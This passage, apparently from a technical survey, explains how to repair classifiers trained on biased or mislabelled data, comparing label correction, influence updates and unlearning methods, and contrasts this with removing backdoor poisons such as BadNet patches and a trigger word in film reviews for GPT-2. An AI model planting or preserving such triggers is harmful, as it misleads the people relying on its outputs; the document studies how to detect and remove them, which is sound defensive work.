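Once an auditor has listed the wrong labels, the model's owner can delete the mislabeled examples or correct their labels, then retrain the model. The owner can instead edit the trained model to approximate the result of retraining. Editing saves time, but the owner still has to decide whether to remove the effect of those examples entirely or replace it with the effect of the corrected labels.

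### Deleting or correcting

Correcting a wrong label replaces it with a right one, whereas deleting the example only removes the wrong label. In the 1,000-label example, the auditor must find at least 21 of the 60 wrong labels for deletion to work, but only 11 for correction, which then leaves 51 right labels and 49 wrong ones. If the auditor has found 15, a model retrained after deletion still misclassifies all 100 of group B's positives. Correction leaves 55 right labels and 45 wrong ones, and the retrained model classifies all 100 positives correctly.

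Correcting labels instead of deleting examples matters even more when few correct labels remain. If the annotators had mislabelled all 100 positives, deleting them would leave no positive examples from group B, and the model would have to extrapolate from group A. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, also argue that removing whole examples makes a model needlessly worse when only their labels are wrong.

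Correcting a flagged label introduces an error if the label was right. With two classes, correcting means flipping the label, which raises the share of right labels only if more than half of the flagged ones are wrong. Deleting the flagged examples raises that share whenever flagged labels are wrong more often than labels in general. If 10% of all labels and 30% of the flagged ones are wrong, deleting the flagged examples raises the share of right labels, while flipping their labels lowers it.

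In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) compared deleting suspect labels with flipping them. They had several language models relabel four text datasets whose labels record whether one passage is factually consistent with another. They then deleted or flipped the original labels that the models confidently contradicted, and fine-tuned a smaller model on the result. Where the language models' confidence exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the contradicted labels in a checked sample were wrong. At high confidence, flipping labels helped the smaller model more than deleting them did. When the researchers picked examples at random instead, few of the labels were wrong, so flipping did more damage than deleting.

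With more than two classes, knowing that a label is wrong doesn't reveal the right one. Li and colleagues' audit, which compares gradient patterns, also proposes a new label for each example it flags. Depending on the dataset, it proposed the correct label for 39% to 93% of the mislabeled examples, with a median of 73%. Deleting the flagged examples avoids having to guess. When the researchers did this and retrained, test accuracy rose in all 22 settings with wrong labels, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Deleting the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction. On clean data, the audit flagged at most 1.2% of examples, and deleting those changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points. It therefore seems sensible to correct labels that a person has checked and to delete examples that only a program has flagged.

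Deleting flagged examples doesn't always help. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) studied models that predict which apps Google will remove from its store. The baseline score was 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Deleting one large group of flagged apps lowered the score by 0.023, because those apps also held useful information. Flipping the labels in a much smaller group made almost no difference. The test labels contained the same kind of errors, so the scores would have understated any real improvement.

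### Correcting labels in one calculated step

Warnecke's team used influence functions to update a finished model directly when its owner corrects some labels:

new weights = old weights − H⁻¹ · (Σ∇L(corrected) − Σ∇L(recorded))

Both sums are over the examples being corrected, with the first using their new labels and the second their old ones. H is the matrix of second derivatives, here summed over the training data instead of averaged.

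In the 1,000-label example, a single weight controls the predicted probability of "positive" for group B's positives, which starts at 0.4. Correcting one label lowers its gradient by 1, from 0.4 to −0.6, and H is 100 × 0.24 = 24. Correcting 15 labels therefore raises the weight by 15/24, which raises the probability to 0.555, compared with 0.55 from retraining. Correcting all 60 raises it to 0.89, compared with 1 from retraining. The formula is accurate for small corrections but underestimates the effect of large ones, although the classification here is right in both cases.

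The researchers also proposed a version that needs less computation because it replaces H⁻¹ with a small constant, which the model's owner has to choose. For models with a bowl-shaped loss, such as logistic regression, but not for deep networks, they proved that the full update, combined with some random noise in training, gives a model statistically close to a retrained one.

Both versions of the update were tested on a small image network trained on CIFAR-10. Swapping labels between pairs of classes, such as cats and trucks, lowered the network's accuracy by about ten points on average. With 2,500 swapped labels, both updates nearly restored the original accuracy, but with 10,000, neither restored enough of it. The update that needs less computation took about ten seconds and the full one took 21 seconds, while retraining took more than 15 minutes.

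One pass of ordinary training on the corrected labels took as long as the faster calculated update and was about as accurate. In another test, a small language model had memorised a telephone number. The calculated updates made the number impossible to extract, but ordinary training often did not. This advantage matters more for privacy than for repairing a biased classifier.

Influence updates have not become the standard repair for deep networks. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) calls them ineffective in practice because the loss isn't bowl-shaped and the estimate of H⁻¹ can be wrong. Researchers are still developing them, for example in *IMU* (2025), a method for owners who no longer have the retain set, and *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025).

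### Editing the model in small steps

Most current methods adjust the weights repeatedly, as ordinary training does, and differ in which examples they use and which way they push.

**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards on the forget set. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each recorded label, whereas gradient ascent raises it:

new weights = old weights + step size × ∇L(forget set)

In the 1,000-label example, gradient ascent moves group B's positives away from "negative", which is the right direction, but it has no built-in stopping point. The push from each wrong label equals the predicted probability of "positive", so it grows from 0.4 towards 1 as the prediction moves away from that label. Gradient ascent also doesn't use the retain set, so in a real network, where different inputs share weights, it could push true negatives towards "positive" as well.

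**Fine-tuning** continues ordinary training on the retain set alone. Group B's 40 correctly labelled positives then pull the prediction towards "positive" with no wrong labels to oppose them. But a network may already fit the retain set almost perfectly, which leaves little loss to drive any change. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *SalUn* by removing a random 10% of CIFAR-10's training images. After fine-tuning on the rest, the network still gave the recorded label for 99.4% of the removed images, compared with 94.8% for a network retrained without them.

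**Random relabelling** gives each example in the forget set a random label, then trains the model on the forget and retain sets together. The random labels have no pattern for the model to learn, so its predictions for these examples depend on similar examples in the retain set. If group B's 60 wrong labels become about 30 positive and 30 negative, the group then has about 70 positive labels and 30 negative. Some versions never assign the old label again, which is the same as correcting it when there are only two classes.

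**SalUn**, short for saliency unlearning, limits which weights can change. Fan's team compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set and select the half of the weights where it is largest, since these affect the wrong labels most. They then apply random relabelling to those weights, with a second loss term that preserves accuracy on the retain set:

new weights = old weights + mask × change

The mask is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for any other. In the paper's test, SalUn differed from a retrained model by an average of 1.2 points across four measures, compared with 7.2 for random relabelling. Almost all of that advantage came from a membership inference attack, which tests privacy. Test accuracy was 93.9% with SalUn and 92.8% with random relabelling, so an owner who only wants to repair a bias may gain little from the mask.

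**MUNBa** tries to balance forgetting against retention. Wu and Harandi (2024), in *MUNBa*, point out that the two goals can pull the weights in opposite directions, and that the one with the larger gradient can drown out the other. They treat the goals as two players in a bargaining game and look for the update d that maximises

log(g_r · d) + log(g_f · d),

where g_r is the direction that improves accuracy on the retain set and g_f the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. Their solution amounts to shrinking or stretching the two directions to equal length and adding them, so the update always points halfway between them. It improves both goals unless they are exactly opposed. Wu and Harandi acknowledge that MUNBa is slower than some alternatives.

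They found that forgetting randomly chosen images often conflicted with learning from the remaining ones. Most of the chosen images were presumably labelled correctly, and forgetting a correctly labelled cat tends to make a network worse at recognising other cats. When the removed labels are wrong, the same change to the network often serves both goals. In group B, forgetting the wrong labels and learning from the right ones both raise the probability of "positive", so balancing the two should matter less.

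### Comparing the methods on different kinds of error

Santana and Cordeiro compared these five methods in August 2026. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on data with wrong labels, then gave each method the exact list of those labels and ten passes over the data. They added artificial errors to CIFAR-10 and to CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and averaged those results over three runs. On both, they used the same step size for every kind of error, except that gradient ascent had a much smaller one to keep it from diverging. They also ran each method once, with different settings, on Food-101N, a collection of about 310,000 food photographs, roughly 20% of them mislabelled. For that run they used the list of wrong labels supplied with the collection.

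The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images in three of their settings. The first setting changes 40% of the labels in certain classes to that of a similar class. The last replaces 30% of the training images with photographs of things outside the ten classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10, class-dependent errors | Food-101N, real errors | Minutes on Food-101N | CIFAR-10, open-set errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
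| Before removal | 89.4% | 71.3% | 703 | 95.1% |
| Retrained | 93.3% | 74.2% | 422 | 93.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.5% | 71.2% | 9 | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.8% | 72.8% | 36 | 93.3% |
| Random relabelling | 92.4% | 73.1% | 41 | 90.5% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 72.9% | 45 | 91.9% |
| MUNBa | 92.2% | 72.8% | 91 | 92.7% |

With class-dependent errors, fine-tuning regained 3.4 of the 3.9 points that retraining did, and the more elaborate methods were no better. On Food-101N, random relabelling regained 1.8 of 2.9 points in a tenth of the time, but the results of the last four methods are too close to rank from a single run. Gradient ascent regained almost nothing on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, this may be because the small step size used to keep it stable also limited how much it changed the model.

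MUNBa was clearly ahead only when 80% of CIFAR-10's labels were symmetric errors, scoring 79.7% against 76.8% for fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 with the same error rate, fine-tuning scored 36.5% and random relabelling 32.1%. A likely reason for random relabelling's lower score is that relabelling 80% of a dataset at random leaves most of its labels wrong.

### Errors that depend on the input

Relabelling did best when the errors depended on the image's content. On CIFAR-100 with 50% errors of this kind, random relabelling came within about three points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10. It beat fine-tuning at all four error rates that Santana and Cordeiro tested, by 1.3 to 3.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-10.

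The researchers suggest that these errors teach the network systematic mistakes, which relabelling counters directly, whereas fine-tuning relies on them fading. The 1,000-label example shows how this could work. If the annotators had mislabelled 95 of group B's 100 positives, only five would remain in the retain set after removal. The model would start with a probability of 0.05 for "positive", and each of the five would push it up with a force of 0.95, or 4.75 in total. Random relabelling would add the other 95 inputs with an average label halfway between the classes, raising the total tenfold to 47.5. With the original 60 errors, relabelling increases the initial push only from 24 to 30. Fine-tuning therefore has the most trouble where errors are concentrated, because few correct examples of the affected kind remain.

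The evidence for a special advantage is modest. On CIFAR-100, results varied by up to three points between runs, and random relabelling also beat fine-tuning by about a point when 20% or 50% of the labels were symmetric errors. None of the five methods used the correct labels, although the researchers knew them for the artificial errors. Fine-tuning on corrected labels might have done better than all five, because it would have used every affected input and no random labels.

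### When removal makes the model worse

With open-set errors, the retrained model scored 93.8% and the original 95.1%, so the owner would have done better to keep the original. The foreign photographs had arbitrary labels, but every genuine CIFAR-10 photograph was labeled correctly, so there were no wrong labels on the kinds of photographs in the test set for removal to correct. Santana and Cordeiro explain that the foreign photographs, as real images, had helped the network learn useful features, and that removing them left a smaller dataset. The retrained model also received fewer weight updates, because it made the same number of passes over less data.

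This also explains the order of the methods in the last column of the table. Gradient ascent came first because it changed the model least. Random relabelling, which replaced one set of arbitrary labels with another, came last.

The results with 60% errors are harder to interpret. Retraining gave 91.0% when all the errors were open-set, but 75.6% when half were open-set and half were wrong labels on genuine photographs. Removing every bad example should leave about 20,000 correctly labelled photographs in both cases, so the two retrained models should have performed about equally well. The result with 30% errors doesn't have this problem.

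The test set contained only the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so it could not measure how the model treats images outside those classes. If a product will receive such images, and the training labels for them follow a pattern, the owner may still want to remove those labels. For example, most of the "image not available" pages in the RVL-CDIP document collection are labeled as advertisements.

### What the comparison leaves untested

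Santana and Cordeiro measured accuracy over the whole test set and did not score the affected inputs separately. A method could therefore leave one rare kind of input misclassified and still appear nearly as accurate as retraining. They also tested incomplete lists of wrong labels, though only with symmetric errors, and accuracy rose steadily as the list grew.

They did not test lists of wrong labels that mistakenly include some correct ones, as lists from real detectors always do. In the experiments by Li's team, about 15% of the examples that confident learning removed had been labelled correctly. Fine-tuning only loses such examples, but random relabelling gives most of them a wrong label, so its small lead over fine-tuning could disappear with a realistic list.

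All the results come from one small architecture, and other tests suggest that rankings of unlearning methods don't carry over well to other settings. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 methods on image classifiers and found that even leading ones worked well in some situations and poorly in others. The savings for large models are also extrapolated. Retraining on Food-101N took seven hours on one graphics card, which many owners could afford, and the comparison didn't measure the cost or accuracy of these edits on a model too expensive to retrain.

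## Biased labels and poisoned examples compared

An auditor who checks part of a large dataset finds only some of its wrong labels. Much of what researchers know about repairing a model from an incomplete list of bad examples comes from experiments with poisoned examples. A model learns a false pattern from both kinds of bad data, but the best method for removing a poison fails on some biased labels. Some methods that work on wrong labels also leave a poison active.

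### How the two differ

| | Biased labels | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Usually none | An attacker wants a particular behaviour |
| What is altered | The label | The input, and often the label too |
| Inputs that suffer | Ordinary inputs of the affected kind | Usually inputs with the trigger, or a few chosen targets |
| How the fault comes to light | A check against trusted labels, or a gap between groups | An odd output in use, or a deliberate attempt to break the model |
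| Whether the right answer is known | Sometimes disputed | Usually obvious to anyone who looks |

In the BadNet attack, a standard test case, an attacker adds a small patch of white pixels to some training images and labels them all as one chosen class. The trained model handles ordinary images normally but assigns any image with the patch to that class. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the attack, because the test images have no patch. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, expect such attacks to be noticed through strange behaviour, such as a permission system that gives an unknown user administrator rights. A model trained on biased labels makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, but test accuracy doesn't reveal them when the test labels come from the same annotators and share their bias.

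A poisoned photograph of a dog still plainly shows a dog, so its correct label is clear, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a tweet is offensive or whether a page is a letter or a memo.

Of these differences, intent is the least useful for choosing a repair. As Goel and colleagues point out, an attacker hired as an annotator and an honest annotator who misreads the guidelines can cause the same kind of mislabelling.

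### Corrective unlearning as a formal problem

Goel's 2024 paper treats both kinds of bad data as one problem, with these parts:

- D is the training data, and M is the bad part of it, whether poisoned or mislabelled.
- F is the forget set, the part of M that the developer has found.
- α = |F|/|M| is the discovery rate.
- The affected domain is every input, old or new, on which M makes the model worse. For BadNet it is all images with the patch.

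An unlearning method receives the trained model, D and F, but no description of what went wrong or list of the remaining bad examples. It must raise corrected accuracy at as low a discovery rate as possible without lowering accuracy on unaffected inputs.

The researchers assume that F is a random sample of M. That would hold if a developer thoroughly checked a random part of the dataset. Lists from automatic detectors are less representative, as confident learning's uneven results on the RVL-CDIP documents showed.

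Deleting private data is a different problem, although it uses many of the same methods. Private examples are usually correct, so removing them tends to lower accuracy, whereas removing bad ones should improve it. The person who asks for deletion also names all the data to delete, so retraining without it gives the ideal result, and the only difficulty is the computation required. When only some of the bad examples have been identified (α below 1), even unlimited computing power may not help.

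The developer then has to infer from F what the rest of M is like. Goel's team warn that this may be impossible when F is small, the inputs have many dimensions and the fault is hard to detect. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) therefore classes corrective unlearning with tasks such as making an image generator forget an artistic style, given some examples of it. The aim is to remove the whole pattern, including what the model learned from unlisted examples.

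### The 2024 experiment

Goel's team poisoned 1% of the training images by putting a white patch over 0.3% of the pixels and labelling every patched image as class zero. They created the biased labels with the interclass confusion test, which swaps the labels of half the examples in two classes. This changed the labels of 5,000 images of cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and 500 images of maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. The team then supplied five methods with between 10% and 100% of the bad examples.

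Two of the methods were retraining and fine-tuning every layer on the retain set. The others were:

- **Bad Teacher**, which trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set and the original model on the retain set.
- **SCRUB**, which alternates between pushing the model away from its original answers on the forget set and preserving its accuracy on the retain set.
- **Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD)**, which shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to other data, with no further training.

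The accuracy column gives the change on CIFAR-10 images without the patch, averaged over the discovery rates. The model started at 90.5%.

| Method | Swapped labels | Trigger | Change in other accuracy, trigger test | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Improved steadily as more were found | No improvement below 80% found | +0.8 points | 49.9 |
| Fine-tuning | Needed a large share found, but beat SCRUB | Poor unless most were found | +1.0 | 10.5 |
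| SCRUB | Needed a large share found | Poor unless most were found, but beat fine-tuning | +0.7 | 16.9 |
| Bad Teacher | Poor | Poor | +0.3 | 33.2 |
| SSD | No improvement at any discovery rate | Worked with 10% found | −8.9 | 1.8 |

No method handled both faults well when the developer had found 80% or less of the bad data. Even retraining, which developers usually regard as the safe choice, left the trigger working after 400 of 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 were found and removed. The researchers saw similar trends when they poisoned only 100 images in the first place, the same number that remained after the removal.

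Later summaries sometimes merge the two results. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, for example, says that existing methods degrade rapidly below a discovery rate of 80%. That accurately describes retraining on poisoned data, but with swapped labels, finding each further batch of mislabeled examples helped.

The team repeated the trigger test on PCam, a collection of lymph node scans that a model sorts into two classes. Most methods behaved as before, but SCRUB now worked well even when the developer had found fewer of the poisoned scans, because only one other answer was possible.

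### Why a few leftover poisoned examples are enough

The 1,000-label example suggests why retraining behaves so differently on the two faults, though Goel's team did not test this explanation. Group B has 100 true positives, 60 of them labelled negative. Suppose an attacker also adds a white square to 60 of group A's positives and labels those 60 negative. No other input has a square. An auditor finds and deletes the same number of bad examples of each kind, and the developer retrains.

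| Deleted, of 60 | Group B's positives: wrong and right labels left | Ideal learner on group B's positives | Positives with a square: wrong and right labels left | Ideal learner on positives with a square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | Wrong | 60 and 0 | Wrong |
| 15 | 45 and 40 | Wrong | 45 and 0 | Wrong |
| 21 | 39 and 40 | Right | 39 and 0 | Wrong |
| 50 | 10 and 40 | Right | 10 and 0 | Wrong |
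| 60 | 0 and 40 | Right | 0 and 0 | Right, if it ignores the unfamiliar square |

In group B, the same kind of input has both right and wrong labels, so deleting 21 wrong ones is enough to give the right ones a majority. Every input with a square is labeled "negative", and this remains true after some of those examples are deleted. An ideal learner would learn the pattern from even one such example. A real network needs more, but evidently fewer than the 100 that remained in Goel's experiment.

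In that experiment, exactly half the labels in each class were swapped at the start. Removing 10% of the swapped labels leaves 47% of the remaining cat and dog labels wrong, and removing half leaves 33% wrong. The model improved gradually as more were removed, although removing any of them should have fixed a model that learned only the majority label. The improvement was probably gradual because real networks also memorise individual wrong labels and apply them to similar images.

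### Why dampening removes a trigger but not swapped labels

SSD measures how important each weight is by averaging the square of its gradient over a set of examples. It does this once for the forget set (I_forget) and once for the wider training data (I_all). If I_forget is more than a chosen multiple of I_all, it shrinks the weight:

new weight = old weight × min(λ · I_all / I_forget, 1)

The setting λ controls how strongly the method shrinks parameters. Undiscovered poisoned images do little harm here because they are too small a part of the wider data to change I_all much. The method also never trains on the retain set, so it can't teach the model the trigger again.

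Goel's team suspected that a few weights carry the trigger, whereas the confusion between two classes is spread over many. To check, they plotted the ratio I_forget/I_all for every weight. With the poison, a few weights had ratios of around 800, far from the rest. With swapped labels, no ratio reached 200. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because on CIFAR-10 the swaps also affected ten times as many images as the poison, which could have lowered the ratios. However, SSD also failed on CIFAR-100, where both faults affected 1% of the data.

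The 1,000-label example suggests a second reason, though this is also an inference. When dampening shrinks the weight that links a white square to "negative", the rest of the input determines the answer, and the network has already learned to classify that input correctly from hundreds of clean positives. In group B, however, a single weight of −0.41 sets the probability of "positive" at 0.4. Shrinking that weight to zero raises the probability only to 0.5, so dampening can make the model undecided about group B's positives but can't teach it the right answer. The weight also matters more to the right labels than to the wrong ones, so there is no good reason for SSD to select it.

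Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) improved SSD for poisons in *Potion*. They attribute much of SSD's damage to noisy estimates that make some weights' importance to the wider data look close to zero, and they use an estimate that produces fewer such extremes. They also replaced the method Goel's team used to choose settings. That method favoured settings that changed the model's answer on every example in the forget set, but about a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images really belong to class zero, so SSD could change those answers only by damaging the model. Potion instead alters more and more weights until the model's accuracy on the forget set's recorded labels has fallen to a fifth of its original level.

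The results are averaged over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, several amounts of poison and all ten discovery rates. The first column compares each method with a model retrained without poison.

| Method | Poison healed | Accuracy lost on other images |
|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.7% | 1.4 points |
| SSD | 83.4% | 5.7 points |
| Retraining on the retain set | 40.7% | None |
| No repair | 18.2% | None |

Potion removed 68% of the poison when given only one poisoned image. A single image can be enough because it contains the same patch as all the other poisoned images. One mislabelled image of a cat is much less helpful for finding other mislabelled cats.

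### Discovery rate and regularity

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, argue that the discovery rate alone can't predict which method will work. They add a second axis, regularity, which is how alike the bad examples are. Regularity is low for random wrong labels, medium for swaps between two classes, and high for examples poisoned with a trigger.

They suggest measuring regularity with a consistency score. The researcher trains models on the clean data plus varying numbers of the bad examples, always leaving out one bad example, and records how often the models predict its wrong label anyway. For an ideal learner, the three versions of the 1,000-label example can be scored by hand:

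| 60 wrong labels | When the learner predicts a left-out wrong label | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered evenly | Never | 0 |
| On group B's positives | When at least 41 of the other 59 are in the data | 19/60 = 0.32 |
| On positives with a white square | When at least one of the other 59 is in the data | 59/60 = 0.98 |

The two axes interact. A random wrong label left in the retain set mostly harms the model's answer on that example, while a poisoned example helps teach the model a general rule, so retraining fails more suddenly as regularity rises. *Example-tied dropout* reserves some neurons for the peculiarities of individual examples during training and switches them off afterwards. It removes random errors well but leaves a trigger in place, because the network stores the trigger in its shared neurons, along with everything else that many examples have in common.

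Potion has the opposite weakness. Its makers designed it for faults that sit in a few weights, and on less regular faults it goes on altering weights until the model breaks. The 2025 experiments used 1,000 bad examples in CIFAR-10, at all three levels of regularity and ten discovery rates. Averaged over those 30 tasks, the results on a half-size network were:

| Method | Bad training examples given their true label | Accuracy on clean test images |
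|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining on the retain set | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |

Gradient ascent did surprisingly well, given that it regained almost no accuracy in Santana and Cordeiro's tests. One reason may be that the scores in the first column are based on the bad training examples themselves, so a method can score well by undoing memorised errors even if the model's answers on new inputs don't improve. Schoepf and colleagues found that the two measures rise and fall together for triggers but are largely unrelated for random errors. The averages also hide large differences between tasks, and gradient ascent did much worse on the less regular ones. REM, the paper's new method, was the only one to do well across all 30.

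### When a bias behaves like a trigger

Natural biases don't all belong in the middle of the regularity scale. Let q be the share of wrong labels on the affected kind of input, which is 0.6 for group B's positives. After an auditor deletes a share d of the wrong labels, the right ones win if q(1 − d) < 1 − q, which means that

d > 2 − 1/q.

If the auditor corrects the labels instead of deleting the examples, the condition is q(1 − d) < ½, or d > 1 − 1/(2q).

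| Share of labels wrong (q) | Share to find if deleting | Share to find if correcting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any | Any |
| 60% | Over 33% | Over 17% |
| 80% | Over 75% | Over 38% |
| 95% | Over 95% | Over 47% |
| 100% | All | Over 50% |

As q approaches 100%, deletion fails as it does for a trigger, because almost no right labels remain to contradict the wrong ones. With correction, the auditor still needs to find only about half of the errors. The deletion threshold is roughly the consistency score for an ideal learner, since both depend on how many wrong labels it takes to outnumber the right ones.

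Automatic labelling can easily produce biases of this kind. For example, under the rule that labels film reviews by the word "pleasant", the phrase "far from pleasant" acts as a trigger that nobody planted. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, deliberately built a very similar fault, in which a word such as "Disney" in a film review triggers the attacker's chosen answer. Schoepf and colleagues say that highly regular bad data is "no different than other concepts the model learns", and compare a trigger with a stop sign.

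The interclass confusion test doesn't cover this case, because it mislabels at most half of each class and no visible feature marks the affected images. SSD's failure on the test is good evidence that dampening won't repair biases like the one tested, but it is little evidence about whether dampening can repair a bias that depends on one feature and affects nearly every input with that feature.

Dampening might work on such a bias, but it would probably harm the model more than dampening a planted trigger does. The model has no other use for a white patch, but it often needs the information in a phrase, a dialect or the colour of a car for other answers. None of these studies tested a natural bias of this kind.

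### When the developer has found every bad example

Removing the effects of bad examples can be difficult even with a complete list of them. In *MUBox*, Li and colleagues gave each unlearning method they tested all the bad examples in two versions of CIFAR-10. In one version, they swapped labels between five pairs of classes, affecting 5% or 10% of each class. In the other, they added a patch to 5,000 images and labelled them as class zero. They judged each repair on the model's accuracy and on whether it still gave the wrong answers it had learned. The table shows some of the methods whose results differed between the two versions, with labels swapped in 5% of each class.

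| Method | Swapped labels | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| SCRUB, SalUn | Repaired | Repaired |
| FCS | Repaired | Attack still worked 35% of the time |
| NIU | Repaired | Attack still often worked |
| SSD | Removed the errors but lowered accuracy | Repaired |
| PGU | Restored accuracy but kept giving the wrong labels to the swapped images | Repaired |

FCS and NIU, both entries in a 2023 unlearning competition, show that a method can work on wrong labels and still fail on a trigger. The researchers used each method's published settings throughout, so some of the failures may reflect poor tuning. The ranking on swapped labels also changed with the number of swaps. PGU preserved accuracy with 2,500 swaps but not with 5,000.

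Pawelczyk's team used subtler attacks and got worse results. They gave eight methods every poisoned example and a tenth of the computing power used in the original training. They tested an image network trained on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, a small language model, trained on film reviews. Besides the attack on film reviews, they used three others. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify particular test images, and an indiscriminate attack lowers its accuracy in general. A Gaussian attack adds faint random noise to images, which does no harm but leaves a trace that researchers can use to check whether the model has forgotten them.

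No method removed all four poisons. Fine-tuning on the retain set worked well against the indiscriminate attack. With 1,250 poisoned images, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. But it typically failed against the targeted and Gaussian attacks. Fine-tuning only the last few layers lowered accuracy to 63.8%, although the same technique had removed most of the confusion between cats and dogs in Goel's 2022 experiments. Gradient ascent helped against targeted and Gaussian poisons in the image network but not in GPT-2, and it lowered the image network's accuracy to chance on the indiscriminate attack.

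Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simple linear models. The first is that poisoned examples move a model's weights much further than the same number of clean ones, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. The second is that poisoned examples move the weights in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so training on clean data can't move them back.

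The white square illustrates the second explanation. An input without a square produces zero gradient for the weight that detects squares. In group B, the right and wrong labels affect the same weight, so this problem arises in fine-tuning only if the annotators mislabelled nearly all of the group's positives.

### Poisons also differ from one another

In *Δ-Influence*, Li and colleagues trace an attack's effect on a single test input back to the training examples responsible. They calculate every training example's influence on the model's answer, then give the test input a random label and blur, rotate or recolour it, recalculating the influences after each change. The changes break the link between the test input and the poisoned examples, so the influence of those examples drops sharply. The method flags examples whose influence drops under nearly all the changes. Retraining without the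 flagged examples brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six tests, compared with three of the six for the earlier influence method it builds on.

Searching from a known poisoned training image was less reliable than searching from a strange output. On CIFAR-10, this search found 8.4% of the images behind a targeted attack, and the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. A developer who notices a strange output should therefore keep it even after finding one of the training examples that caused it.

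The share of poisoned examples the developer had to find depended on the attack. An attack that spread a faint pattern over the whole image kept working unless nearly all the poisoned examples were removed, and the researchers recommend it as a harder test than BadNet. For the targeted attack on CIFAR-10, the method flagged only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but removing those stopped the attack completely, while removing the other 80.6% left it fully effective. A discovery rate can therefore be misleading, because it gives every bad example equal weight.

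Most of the flagged examples were clean. In the BadNet test on CIFAR-10, 17.6% of the flagged images were poisoned and about 2,300 were clean. Retraining and fine-tuning worked well despite these false alarms, but SCRUB and SSD lost accuracy because they actively push the model away from every flagged example. A poisoned dataset usually has plenty of other clean images to learn from. With biased labels, false alarms could do more harm even under retraining. If a detector flagged all of group B's positives, removing them would also remove the 40 correct labels that the repair depends on.

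## Removing a bias without a full list of the bad labels

Retraining with an incomplete list of wrong labels can teach the model the bias again, and the five editing methods that Santana and Cordeiro compared also need a list. Other methods compensate for a missing or partial list by using, for example, the examples that the model fits best, fresh examples of the suspected error, spare neurons that absorb the error, or a copy of the model from before it was trained on the bad labels. Each method assumes something about the bias, and some of these assumptions can fail when the model has learned the bias well.

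### Trusting the examples a model fits best

Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers, called activations, and multiplies it by a table of weights. Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAP* that a network needs extra, spurious activations to fit wrong labels. Their five-step method, Scaled Activation Projection (SAP), weakens activations that correctly labelled examples hardly use.

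1. Run the finished model on its training data and take the 1,000 examples with the lowest loss as the trusted set. Nobody checks these labels.
2. Record the activations that enter each layer when the model processes the trusted examples.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to each layer's record. This finds a set of perpendicular directions, along with the share s of the total variation that each direction accounts for.
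4. Give each direction an importance between 0 and 1:

   λ = α·s / ((α − 1)·s + 1)

5. Multiply the layer's weights W by a matrix that shrinks each direction to its importance:

   new W = W · U Λ Uᵀ,

   where the columns of U are the directions and Λ holds their importances.

The setting α controls how much of its strength each direction keeps. A value of 30,000 worked well for artificial errors. At that value, a direction that accounts for 1% of the variation keeps 99.7% of its strength, while one that accounts for 0.0001% keeps 3%. SAP changes the weights only once, and tuning it took 16 trials, compared with about 675 for SCRUB.

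The table gives test accuracy for a small image network when 25% of the training labels are wrong. In the "similar classes" rows, the label errors are between cats and dogs and between cars and trucks or, in CIFAR-100, between classes in the same broad category. SCRUB received 1,000 correctly labelled examples and 200 mislabelled ones.

| Dataset and errors | Before | SAP | SCRUB | Fine-tuned on 5,000 correct labels | Retrained on all the correct labels |
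|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 79.5% | 85.5% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10, similar classes | 86.4% | 87.9% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 54.8% | 58.7% | 57.4% | 57.3% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes | 57.8% | 60.8% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 71.2% |

SAP gained six points on CIFAR-10 with random label errors, which is impressive for a method that needs no checked labels. When the errors were between similar classes, it regained only 1.5 of the 6.7 lost points, and the results of the three repairs were too close to rank. On Clothing1M, whose label errors are real, SAP raised the accuracy of a vision transformer by 2.31 points, from 69.1% to 71.4%. On a set of web images, it gained 0.9 points.

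### Whether low loss still marks correct labels

SAP assumes that low-loss examples are correctly labelled and that they represent the inputs the model needs to get right. In the 1,000-label example, an ideal learner has these losses:

| Examples | Number | Loss on each |
|---|---|---|
| All of group A, and group B's true negatives | 900 | 0 |
| Group B's positives, wrongly labelled negative | 60 | 0.51 |
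| Group B's positives, correctly labelled positive | 40 | 0.92 |

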